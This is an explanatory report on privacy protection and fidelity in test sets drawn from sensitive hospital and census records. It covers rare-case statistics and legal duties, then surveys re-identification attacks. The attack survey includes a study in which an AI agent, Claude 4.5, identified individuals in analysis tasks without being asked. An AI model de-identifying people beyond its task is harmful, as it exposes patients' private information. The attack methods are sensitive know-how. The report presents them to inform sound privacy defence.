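# Privacy protection and fidelity in test sets built from sensitive administrative records

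## Test sets made from sensitive records, and why their rare cases are hard to protect

Administrative records are the data an institution collects to do its work, such as hospital charts, census returns, and tax and benefit files. Researchers turn these records into test sets, which are fixed collections of cases with known answers that evaluators use to score a system. The system may be a language model that reads hospital charts or a statistical model that predicts who has public health insurance. Institutions that hold the records have a legal duty to keep the people in them from being identified, so they alter, replace or withhold records before outsiders can use them. The result is a protected test set.

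Privacy protection reduces fidelity only a little where thousands of records look alike. It reduces fidelity far more for a rare case, meaning a kind of record that few people have and on which a wrong answer would do serious harm.

### What real records add to a test

Most tests of medical language models don't use real patient data. The review *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* covered 187 studies of eye care and found that 45 used such data, 94 used general questions or virtual patients, and 48 gave too little detail to tell.

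Exam questions are the usual substitute. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, point out that licensing exams supply every necessary fact at the start and ask for one answer from a list. A doctor in an emergency department has to work out which facts to gather. Exam scores can also depend on how the questions are worded. *CLEAR* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewording common benchmark questions was enough to lower the scores of 34 models.

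Hospital records are messy in ways that exam writers would not think to invent. MIMIC-IV is a well-established database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *MIMIC-IV*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) describe 364,627 patients who came to its emergency department or intensive care units between 2008 and 2022, and their 546,028 hospital stays. They did not clean the data, so that the database would reflect a working hospital, and they warn users to expect implausible values. At one point 713,117 rows in the medication table, about 2.5%, had no link to a hospital stay because the entries fell outside the documented times of admission and discharge.

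Hager and colleagues built a test from 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients who had acute abdominal pain and one of four diagnoses. Each model saw the patient's history and had to request examinations, laboratory results and scans. Llama 2 Chat, an open model, diagnosed 58.8% of patients correctly when given all the information and 45.5% when it had to request it. Accuracy fell by 11 and 13 points for two other models. All three models are long obsolete, but exam questions could not have measured this drop.

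Newer tests are more demanding. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned MIMIC-IV cases into 324 four-turn sessions in which a physician makes vague requests and the model must query the record or question a simulated patient. Leading models were still unreliable. The team kept only patients whose files held enough data to support a scenario, so it had excluded some patients before any question of privacy arose. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a language model that writes new questions and answers from de-identified records (records without names and other identifying details) as a hospital adds patients. Nineteen physicians validated this generator once, at the start.

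A model can score higher than doctors on real records. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 model 76 real emergency cases. At triage, the first assessment on arrival, it named the right or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of them, against 55.3% and 50.0% for two attending physicians. A preview version of o1 had scored 88.6% on the same measure across 70 published teaching cases. The two o1 scores are only loosely comparable, because a triage note contains very little information, but Brodeur and colleagues suspect that cases edited for teaching overstate how well models would do on messy data.

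Census data offer the same attraction on a larger scale. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced Folktables, a software package built on the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year and which people must by law answer. The Bureau publishes a sample of the individual responses, known as microdata, and Folktables turns them into tasks that involve predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, has a job, has moved in the past year, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. The income task for 2018 alone covers 1,664,500 people. The Bureau protects the microdata before publishing them, partly by giving only a broad location for each person, so a researcher can test a model on Texas but not on one small town in it.

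### How ordinary details identify a person

A direct identifier, such as a name, social security number or medical record number, points to one person by itself. Removing these is the first step, but it is not enough, because quasi-identifiers remain. A quasi-identifier, such as age, postcode or admission date, helps single out a person when combined with other details. Here are five invented patients whose names the hospital has already deleted.

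| Patient | Age | Postcode | Admitted | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 4410 | 9 March | Rare, often fatal condition |
| B | 47 | 4410 | 12 March | Broken wrist |
| C | 47 | 4420 | 9 March | Pneumonia |
| D | 63 | 4410 | 9 March | Appendicitis |
| E | 63 | 4420 | 12 March | Asthma |

Suppose a neighbour knows patient A's age and postcode and saw the ambulance on 9 March. Any one of these facts matches three patients, any two together match two, and all three match only A, so the neighbour learns A's diagnosis. Linking a record without a name to the person it describes is called re-identification.

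The hospital could publish less precise details, such as an age band of 40 to 69 and only the month of admission. Patients A, B and D would then look the same, as would C and E, and the neighbour could no longer pick out A by age and date. But a colleague who has heard that someone in postcode 4410 has the rare condition could still find A and read the rest of the record. The diagnosis is a quasi-identifier for a patient like A, but the hospital can't remove it from a test set meant to test diagnosis.

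### Why rarity is both the value and the danger

*Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a multi-billionaire in a dataset about wealth. An artificial copy of that dataset must either get the figures for the very rich wrong or risk revealing something about this person. Published tables have the same weakness. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), confidentiality risks are highest for small areas and small population groups.

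In an invented hospital test set of 20,000 emergency admissions, 20 patients have a rare and often fatal condition, and the system under test detects 15 of them, or 75%. Overall accuracy is almost useless here, because a system that never flagged the condition would still be right about 19,980 patients, or 99.9%. The hospital needs to know the detection rate, which depends on only 20 records, so each record changes it by five percentage points.

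Now suppose the hospital's privacy officer judges five of those 20 patients too recognisable and withholds their records. The test set shrinks by one record in 4,000, too little to notice in the totals. The system's score falls to 10 out of 15, or 67%, if it had detected all five, and rises to 15 out of 15 if they were the five it had missed, though the system itself is unchanged. The higher score is quite plausible, since an odd presentation, such as a disease of old age in a 19-year-old, could both confuse the system and make the patient easy to recognise.

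### The legal duties

A hospital or census office cannot simply accept this risk. *Title 13, Census*, part of the US Code, governs the US census. Section 9 bars officials from using people's answers for anything but statistics and, with a few statutory exceptions, from letting anyone but sworn staff examine individual reports. It also forbids publishing anything from which a reader could identify a particular person's or business's data.

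US hospitals must follow the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule, and its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains two accepted ways to de-identify records. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes a fixed list of identifiers. Under Expert Determination, an expert must find that the risk of identification is "very small". The rule, as quoted in the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *OCR Publishes Guidance for De-Identifying PHI*, covers the risk from information used "alone or in combination with other reasonably available information". The expert therefore has to consider what other people may already know, such as a neighbour who saw the ambulance.

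In Europe the main constraint is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Jordon and colleagues list it with HIPAA among the laws that forbid careless sharing of data about individuals, and describe the long approvals researchers face as a result.

These laws mostly prohibit certain outcomes and let institutions choose how to prevent them. The Census Bureau has lost much of that freedom. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order in force since 4 June 2026, bans "noise infusion" (adding random values to data) in the statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes reducing detail the preferred method and withholding data a last resort. The Census Bureau interprets the ban as also covering record swapping and synthetic data. It plans to bring the American Community Survey fully into line by 2029,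 so the source data for Folktables will probably change. Files already published will stay as they are, and the order does not apply to hospitals.

The department's stated aim is accuracy, but the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines doubts that the order will achieve it. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, he argues that the agencies still have a duty of confidentiality but fewer tools for meeting it, which will make future releases less useful, less safe, or both.

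### Four ways to protect a test set

An institution can suppress a value, a table cell or a whole record by withholding it, or coarsen a value by making it less precise, as with the age band above. Johnson and colleagues did both in MIMIC-IV, deleting names and putting every patient over 89 into a single age group.

Noise infusion changes data or published results by random amounts. Its most rigorous form satisfies differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of any published result. Noise that changes a count by five matters little when the count is 19,980 ordinary admissions, but it is a 25% error when the count is 20.

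Synthetic data are artificial records, either generated by a model fitted to real records or written from other sources. No row has to correspond to a real patient, but Jordon and colleagues warn that synthetic data are not private by default, because a model can memorise and reproduce the records it was fitted to.

The last option is to leave the records where they are. The evaluator tests the system in a secure enclave, a controlled computing environment, and takes away only the scores. This avoids distorting the rare cases, but outsiders cannot look at the cases behind a score. MIMIC-IV is a compromise, with altered records that only credentialed researchers may use. Jordon and colleagues think synthetic data is useful for speeding up development, but that anyone planning to deploy a tool should first evaluate it on real data.

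### Fidelity and validity

Fidelity and validity are easy to confuse when judging these methods. Fidelity is how closely a protected dataset reproduces the patterns of the original records, and validity is whether a score supports the claim someone makes from it.

Genuine records can give a misleading score. Before Folktables, more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness used UCI Adult, a dataset from a 1994 Census Bureau survey in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Ding and colleagues report that a standard model is right for 85% of all cases, 91.4% of the Black people in the data and 92.7% of the women. The two groups score higher because fewer of their members earned more than $50,000, which was at the 76th percentile of incomes overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A rule that always answered "below" would therefore be right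 about 76%, 88% and 89% of the time. The model's gain over that rule is about nine points overall and less than four in either group. The misleading scores result from the dataset makers' choice of threshold, not from privacy protection.

Johnson and colleagues moved each patient's dates by a random number of days into the years 2100 to 2200, so every date in MIMIC-IV is false. Because they used one shift per patient, measurements taken four hours apart remain four hours apart. The data can therefore test whether a system notices kidneys failing over two days, but not whether it notices an outbreak, because two patients with the same published date may have arrived years apart.

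Some claims cannot be tested with records alone. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a trial in which language models identified 95% of conditions from complete descriptions written by doctors, while members of the public who consulted the same models identified 34%. They attribute 31 points of the gap to how the test presented its cases, which a better test could fix, and the other 30 to what people did with the answers, which only a study of people can measure. Raman and colleagues do not expect these figures, which come from one trial, to carry over to others.

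A test set can also appear to have excellent fidelity but lack validity, most likely for rare cases. Suppose the hospital replaces its 20,000 admissions with synthetic ones that match the originals on age, length of stay and the frequency of every diagnosis, including 20 cases of the rare condition. If the generator gave those 20 the textbook symptoms, the system might detect 19 of them. The summary tables would still match those of the real records, but the hospital would believe that its system misses one such patient in 20 when it really misses one in four.

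## Deciding what the test must show and how many rare cases that takes

The hospital with the synthetic admissions should have written down, before it generated any records, that the test must measure the miss rate on one rare condition. Nobody did, so the hospital checked its synthetic data against other things. A hospital that first decides what the test must show can look for a privacy protection that leaves the records it needs intact, and can find out whether it has enough of them.

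*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a useful template, in which every measurement is the amount of some concept in a population of instances. To fit it, a claim such as "the system is accurate in emergency care" could be replaced with "the share of patients with this condition whom the system misses, among adults who come to this emergency department." Defining the population needs the most care here, because withholding a few recognisable patients changes it.

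Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. In a policy brief, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), they apply this to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They conclude that a high score largely supports the claim that a system can answer such questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general and very little to one about general reasoning.

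*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends fixing the standard of evidence before testing where feasible, and rejects any universal accuracy threshold. The standard should depend on how severe the errors are, who suffers them and whether anyone can reverse them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

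### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Hospital example | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | The system names the right diagnosis for 95% of admissions | A representative sample of all admissions |
| Order of several systems | System B detects the rare condition more often than system A | Enough cases on which the systems disagree |
| Gap between groups | The system misses the condition more often in women than in men | A reliable group label and enough cases in the smaller group |
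| Failure rate on a named rare condition | The system misses 25% of patients who have the condition | Enough real patients with the condition, including odd presentations |
| Absence of a certain harmful failure | The system never recommends a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy | Thousands of independent cases in which the failure could happen |

Average accuracy is the easiest claim to support and usually the easiest to protect. Suppose the system names the right diagnosis for 19,000 of the 20,000 patients, or 95.0%, including 15 of the 20 with the rare condition. If it missed all 20, the average would fall to 94.9%. The hospital could not distinguish that drop from chance, which alone moves an average over 20,000 patients by about 0.3 points either way. The average also depends on how the test makers chose the cases. Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of benchmarks relied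 at least partly on convenient data.

A privacy protection that makes the average score inaccurate can still preserve the ranking of two systems if it lowers both scores equally. Testing both systems on the same records does not ensure this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For instance, if the hospital replaces exact ages with age bands, the score of a system that makes good use of exact ages will fall more than the score of one that ignores them.

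The other difficulty is the small number of rare cases. Suppose system A detects 15 of the 20 rare cases and system B detects 17, because B catches three patients whom A misses and misses one whom A catches. The comparison depends only on those four patients. If the two systems were equally good, the four would split three to one, or more unevenly, 10 times in 16, so the result is little evidence that B is better.

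Comparing two systems takes more cases than setting a limit on one system's failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the numbers for tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. If 299 cases produce no harmful output, an evaluator can rule out a harm rate of 1% at the usual 5% significance level. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% rate, the evaluator needs about 3,679 cases for each model. Running both models on the same cases usually reduces that number, because the evaluator can compare them case by case.

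How precisely a test can measure a gap between groups depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If the 20 patients are 8 women and 12 men, and the system detects 5 of the women and 10 of the men, the detection rates are 63% and 83%. The 95% intervals (explained below) run from 31% to 86% for the women and from 55% to 95% for the men, so the results are consistent with a large gap, no gap, or a modest gap in the women's favor. Labels such as sex and ethnicity are also quasi-identifiers, so a privacy protection may remove the column needed to compare the groups.

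### The failure rate on a rare condition

The hospital's 75% detection rate comes from 20 patients, and another 20 would probably have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the hospital repeated the exercise with many new samples and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

For samples this small, a good choice is the interval that Wilson (1927) introduced in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the formula:

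(p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The calculation for 15 detections in 20 cases follows.

1. The observed rate p is 0.75, and z² is 3.84.
2. The first part of the numerator is 0.75 + 3.84/40 = 0.846.
3. Under the square root, 0.75 × 0.25/20 = 0.0094 and 3.84/1,600 = 0.0024. They add up to 0.0118, whose root is 0.1085, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.213.
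4. The denominator is 1 + 3.84/20 = 1.192.
5. The limits are (0.846 − 0.213)/1.192 = 0.531 and (0.846 + 0.213)/1.192 = 0.888.

The true detection rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Most hospitals would treat a system that misses nearly half of these patients differently from one that misses one in nine.

The formula most textbooks teach, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is simpler. It gives a reasonable-looking 56% to 94% here, but for a system that detected all 20 patients it gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Wilson's formula gives 84% to 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval contains the true rate. With 20 cases, an interval labelled 99% contains it only 88.3% of the time on average. For 40 cases or fewer, they recommend either Wilson's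 interval or the similar Jeffreys interval.

The hospital can also work backwards from the precision it wants. If the detection rate is near 75%, a margin of about 10 points either way requires 72 patients with the condition, and a margin of 5 points requires 288. At one such patient per 1,000 admissions, that means 72,000 or 288,000 admissions. A fixed margin doesn't work for very small rates, since an estimate of 1% plus or minus 5 points is useless. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, therefore argue for setting the margin relative to the rate. Estimating a 1% miss rate to within half a point requires roughly 1,500 patients with the condition.

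These intervals account only for chance variation. If privacy protection has removed the harder cases, a larger sample gives a narrower interval around the wrong rate. Any noise the hospital adds to its published scores creates further uncertainty. The hospital also cannot reach 72 patients by adding 52 synthetic ones unless it has shown that systems fail on the synthetic patients as they do on real ones.

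### Showing that a failure does not happen

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and moves low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack to ordinary wards. None of the first 100 such patients has a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but this result does not prove that it is zero.

The rule of three puts the highest plausible failure rate after n cases with no failure at about 3/n, which is 3% for the 100 patients. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), as some surgeons were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of operations.

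If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 cases. If one case fails, the requirement rises to about 4,740.

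With only 20 cases, the approximation 3/n gives 15%, slightly above the exact limit of 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a procedure for evaluating AI systems, reports the same 13.9% limit for 20 components with no false alarms. This counted as a pass because the tolerance had been set at 20% beforehand. A hospital would hardly accept a system that might miss 14% of patients with an often fatal condition, even if it had caught all 20 in the test.

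The test cases have to be ones in which the failure could occur. A run of 3,000 ordinary admissions contains about three patients with the rare condition, so it can't show that the system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on object detection with laser sensors, applies the limit separately to each condition under test. By the same reasoning, the hospital would need about 3,000 patients with the rare condition, which would take about three million admissions, more than any single hospital is likely to have. A claim about drug allergies is more realistic to test because recorded allergies are common.

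The cases must also be independent, and hospital stays often aren't. MIMIC-IV has about three stays for every two patients, and a system that fails on one of a patient's stays is more likely to fail on another. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cases in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 10 cases per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 cases count as about 1,580 independent ones. The limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 530, though Kaur treats this use of the correction as an approximation.

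Some statisticians object that the rule of three ignores everything known before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an analyst should combine the results of a test with no failures with what was already known, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". This is sound advice for a hospital with good results from similar hospitals, but it is riskier when the prior knowledge comes from the company selling the system or from earlier tests that lacked the same hard cases.

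### Oversampling the rare cases

A hospital usually has more records than its doctors can check. Suppose it has 200,000 admissions from ten years, including 200 cases of the rare condition, and its doctors have time to confirm the diagnosis in 2,000 records. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about two rare cases. If the hospital instead takes all 200 and draws the other 1,800 at random from the rest, it has oversampled the rare condition. If the system detects 150 of the 200, the Wilson interval narrows to between 69% and 80%.

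One patient in ten in the test set now has a condition that affects one in 1,000 at the hospital, so any claim about the whole department needs reweighted results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the method for tests of AI systems in general. The evaluator scores each class of case, then weights the score by how often that class occurs in practice. Here each ordinary case gets 111 times the weight of a rare one.

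Suppose the system also raises a false alarm for 18 of the 1,800 ordinary patients. In the test set, 150 of its 168 alarms are correct, or 89%. After reweighting, the 18 false alarms represent 1,998 patients, so only 150 of 2,148 alarms are correct, or 7%. A doctor in the department would see the 7% rate. It is also less certain than the 89%, because it depends on 18 ordinary patients. The interval around their rate runs from about 1,270 to 3,150 false alarms.

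Oversampling reduces privacy for patients with the rare condition. An ordinary patient has less than a 1% chance of being in the test set, so a neighbour who finds a matching record can't be sure whose it is. But all 200 patients with the rare condition are in the set, so a neighbour who knows of someone's diagnosis can be sure that person's record is there. The weights reveal this, because a weight of 1 means that the file includes every patient of that kind.

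Bun, Drechsler and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Privacy Loss in Survey Sampling*, quantify the effect for statistics published under differential privacy, where a smaller privacy budget, ε, means stronger protection. If each person enters the sample independently with probability r, their effective budget is ln(1 + r(e^ε − 1)). With ε = 1, an ordinary patient sampled at 0.9% has an effective budget of about 0.015, while a patient who is certain to be included has the full 1. Bun and colleagues also found that sampling can weaken the guarantee when the number of people drawn from each group depends on the data. Their formula does not cover a file of individual records, but protection also differs there because it is harder to tell whether any one person was included when their group is sampled at a low rate.

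Pooling records can reduce the exposure. Five hospitals of this size would together have 1,000 patients with the condition and could sample 200 of them, a rate of 20%. The interval would be as narrow as before, and the effective budget for each of these patients would fall from 1 to about 0.3. The hospitals would first need a lawful way to combine their records.

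## Finding out who could be identified from the records

The hospital now has a draft test set of 2,000 records, including all 200 of its patients with the rare condition. Before choosing how to protect the records, it needs to know which of these people an outsider could identify. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who tried to identify people in released data. They identified anywhere from a fraction of one percent of people to almost everyone, depending on how much each record contained and what the attacker already knew.

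### How a linkage attack works

A linkage attack joins released records without names to an outside source with names, using quasi-identifiers that appear in both, such as date of birth, sex and postcode. (Reconstruction is a different attack, which works back from published tables to individual records.) If exactly one released record fits exactly one named person, the attacker has a probable identification but still has to confirm it, because the record's real owner may be missing from the outside source or one of the sources may contain an error.

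The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney did the best-known linkage in 1997, when Massachusetts was about to share medical data on state employees. The state had removed the names but kept each person's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code, the US postcode. As Sweeney recounts in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, 365 birthdays, two sexes and 78 years of life make 56,940 combinations, more than twice the roughly 25,000 residents of an average ZIP code. She bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. Governor William Weld's combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code was unique both among the city's 54,805 voters and in the medical file.

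Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 census tables to estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together probably single out 87% of Americans. The share falls to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the ZIP code estimate on the 2000 census and got 63%.

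A person can be unique in a dataset and still be hard to identify. In the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their DNA, about 579 people had given their birth date, sex and ZIP code. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that Sweeney's team named 241 of them, or 42%, and that the project confirmed 97% of the names. Even Golle's estimate of how many people are unique on these details would have predicted more matches, probably because public records don't list everyone.

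### Hospital records and news stories

Washington State used to sell a file of all 648,384 hospital stays in 2011 for $50. The file omitted names but included the hospital, diagnoses, ZIP code, sex, month of discharge and age in months. Sweeney collected newspaper stories about people taken to hospital, mostly after road accidents, and looked for 81 of these people in the file. Of the 81, 35 (43%) matched exactly one record, 10 matched two, 11 matched three or more, and 25 matched none. A reporter reached eight of the 35 by telephone, and all eight confirmed the match. Ten of the 35 records also mentioned matters such as drug dependency or venereal disease.

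Sweeney gave five harder cases, one of them a sky-diving accident, to a temporary worker with no training in computing, statistics or medicine. The worker found the right record for all five in two working days, using free information online.

Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, repeated the Washington experiment and matched 69 of 244 people in Maine (28.3%) and 16 of 47 in Vermont (34%). They relied on the accuracy of the Washington results rather than contacting patients to confirm the matches.

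Vermont's file had looked much safer. It gave age groups and grouped ZIP codes, and only 1.7% of its records were unique on age group, sex, area, hospital and quarter of admission, compared with 53.6% in Maine, which published exact ages and towns. In Vermont, those details matched only two of the 47 people to a single record. When Yoo and colleagues also compared diagnoses, discharge status and length of stay, the number rose to 16. They suggest that Vermont's match rate was higher than Maine's because its file covered every emergency visit, so the people in the news were more likely to be in it. But the rise from two to 16 came from the medical details, so a hospital that counts only unique combinations of age, sex and place will underestimate its risk.

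Yoo and colleagues then reduced both files to the Safe Harbor standard by removing the quarter of admission and all small geographic areas. Matches fell to 8 of 244 in Maine (3.3%) and 5 of 47 in Vermont (10.6%). The Vermont figure is imprecise, with a Wilson interval from about 5% to 23%.

### Records with hundreds of details

In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, look back on the attack they published in 2008. Their method scored each record by how well it fitted a few known facts about a person, giving more weight to obscure films than to popular ones. It declared a match only if the best record scored well above the second best. Eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, with dates up to 14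 days off, were enough to single out 99% of the records. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough.

These rates assume that the attacker already has the ratings. When Narayanan and Shmatikov tried to find real people by comparing the file with a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, they got a strong match for two. The editor of the newsletter KDnuggets (2007) pointed out that both had unusual ratings of less popular films, and concluded that the method might expose only an "extreme few". A test set built around rare cases could still be at risk, because it would include many people with unusual records.

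Language models have since made this kind of attack easier. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) drew pools of 1,000 Netflix users and gave AI agents a few deliberately inaccurate ratings from one user in each pool. With two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time. The 2008 method found 56.0%, or 60.2% when it allowed larger errors in the dates. With eight ratings, every method exceeded 97%. The 2008 method needed hand-tuned settings, while the agents worked from general instructions in plain language. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude 4.5.

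In 2016 the Australian Department of Health published three decades of medical billing records for about 2.9 million people, a 10% sample of the population. It had encrypted the identity numbers, kept only the year of birth and shifted dates by up to two weeks. In 2017 Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne reported that a few ordinary facts, such as the dates of childbirth or surgery, were often enough to single out one patient. They found unique records that matched public information about seven prominent Australians, including three current or former members of parliament. Because the file was a sample, a unique record could have belonged to someone else with the same history, but they used a second public dataset to show that some matches were very probably right.

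Narayanan and Shmatikov conclude that making a few details less precise no longer protects people's privacy when each person has hundreds or thousands of recorded events. A hospital stay with many timed laboratory results and prescriptions is this kind of record. It has some natural protection because few outsiders know a stranger's potassium level on a certain morning. The main concern is details that a neighbour, employer or newspaper could know.

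### Free text

Patients who could be identified are harder to count in doctors' notes than in tables, because the story itself can identify a patient even if software has removed every name and date. A rare diagnosis can identify a patient in both notes and tables. According to *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025), the writing style of a single sentence can reveal which doctor was in charge.

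Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured the risk of re-identification on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. After scrubbing the notes, they trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient, including sex, borough, type of insurance and the month of the note. They then searched a list of all the hospital's patients for those who matched the guesses and picked one at random. At best, they identified the right person for 0.34% of patients, compared with 0.0091% when they guessed the most common value of each fact. The 0.34% figure is too high for most situations, because an attacker would rarely have the full patient list. But it could also be too low, because the model was small and old, and a real attacker could use other sources such as social media to rule out more patients.

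In the same paper, the model scored 78.4 at predicting a patient's borough from scrubbed notes and 82.8 from unscrubbed ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 58.6 from the diagnosis alone, which has to stay in a test set for diagnosis.

Earlier work had found higher rates. DIRI, a 2024 study at Weill Cornell Medicine by John Morris and colleagues, used a language model to match scrubbed notes to patients. The model matched 9% of notes to the right patient even after the most thorough of three scrubbing programs had processed them.

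Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tried to recover the masked text itself. Their system searches a collection of background documents for relevant text, and a language model then proposes the missing words. On Wikipedia biographies, it restored 6% of the masked passages exactly with no background documents, 8% with general articles, 10% with everything except the original biography, and 80% when the collection included the original.

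To test whether refilling the gaps helps identify people, Charpentier and Lison had a second model rank 127 possible people for European court cases. The right person was in its top ten for 28% of the masked cases, and for 61% after the first model refilled the gaps with access to the original documents. They conclude that the risk of naming someone stays fairly small unless the attacker has the original document or a short list of candidates. They found higher rates for clinical notes, but those notes were synthetic, so the rates may not carry over to real patients. In a hospital, staff are the people most likely to have both the original and a short list.

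Agents that can search the web are much better at identifying people who write about themselves. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. After the identifying details were removed, the agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. Lermen and colleagues say that these people were much easier to find than most, since they had never tried to hide. In a harder trial on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the agent named 9 of 33, as far as the team could verify by hand. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006, choosing ones with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. They confirmed the identity it proposed in ten cases.

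A typical patient leaves far less material for such an agent to compare with a hospital note, which probably explains much of the difference between 67% and 0.34%. But a patient with a rare disease who posts about it in a support group, or whose family raises money for treatment, is more like the Hacker News users.

People who use a test set may also identify patients without meaning to. Ko and colleagues built small artificial cases in which an agent had an ordinary analysis task and two overlapping datasets. Claude 4.5 named the right individual in 16 of 20 cases without being asked. Instructions to respect privacy reduced this but also made the agent worse at its task.

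### Doubts about the evidence

Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed the published re-identification attacks in 2011 and found only 14. Most were small and used data that had not been de-identified to an accepted standard. In the one attack on health data that met such a standard, researchers correctly identified two of about 15,000 patients. El Emam and colleagues judged the evidence too limited to show whether de-identification works.

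Sweeney objects that this attack only repeated the Weld method on data that no longer contained the details it needs, so it reveals little about other methods. The results from Maine and Vermont support her, since news stories still matched 3% of people in Maine and 11% in Vermont after the files met Safe Harbor. Those rates don't apply to patients in general, though, because newspapers don't report most hospital stays.

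Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, questioned the Weld story in 2012. Cambridge had nearly 100,000 residents, so a list of 54,805 voters could not rule out another man in the ZIP code with Weld's birthday. Press coverage of the governor's collapse and hospital stay made the match convincing. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Latanya Sweeney Fights for Data Privacy, One State at a Time* reports that others have argued Weld was easy to find only because he was famous. Sweeney says her critics distorted the facts of her experiments. Barth-Jones's point about the voter list is sound, but fame is a weaker explanation, because most of the people Sweeney later traced in Washington were in the news only for an accident or an assault.

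In *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, accepted Sweeney's genome results but denied that they discredited de-identification. The Maine figures partly support this, since de-identifying the records to the Safe Harbor standard removed almost nine in ten of the matches. The people who could still be matched had injuries and treatment distinctive enough to identify them without a date or a town.

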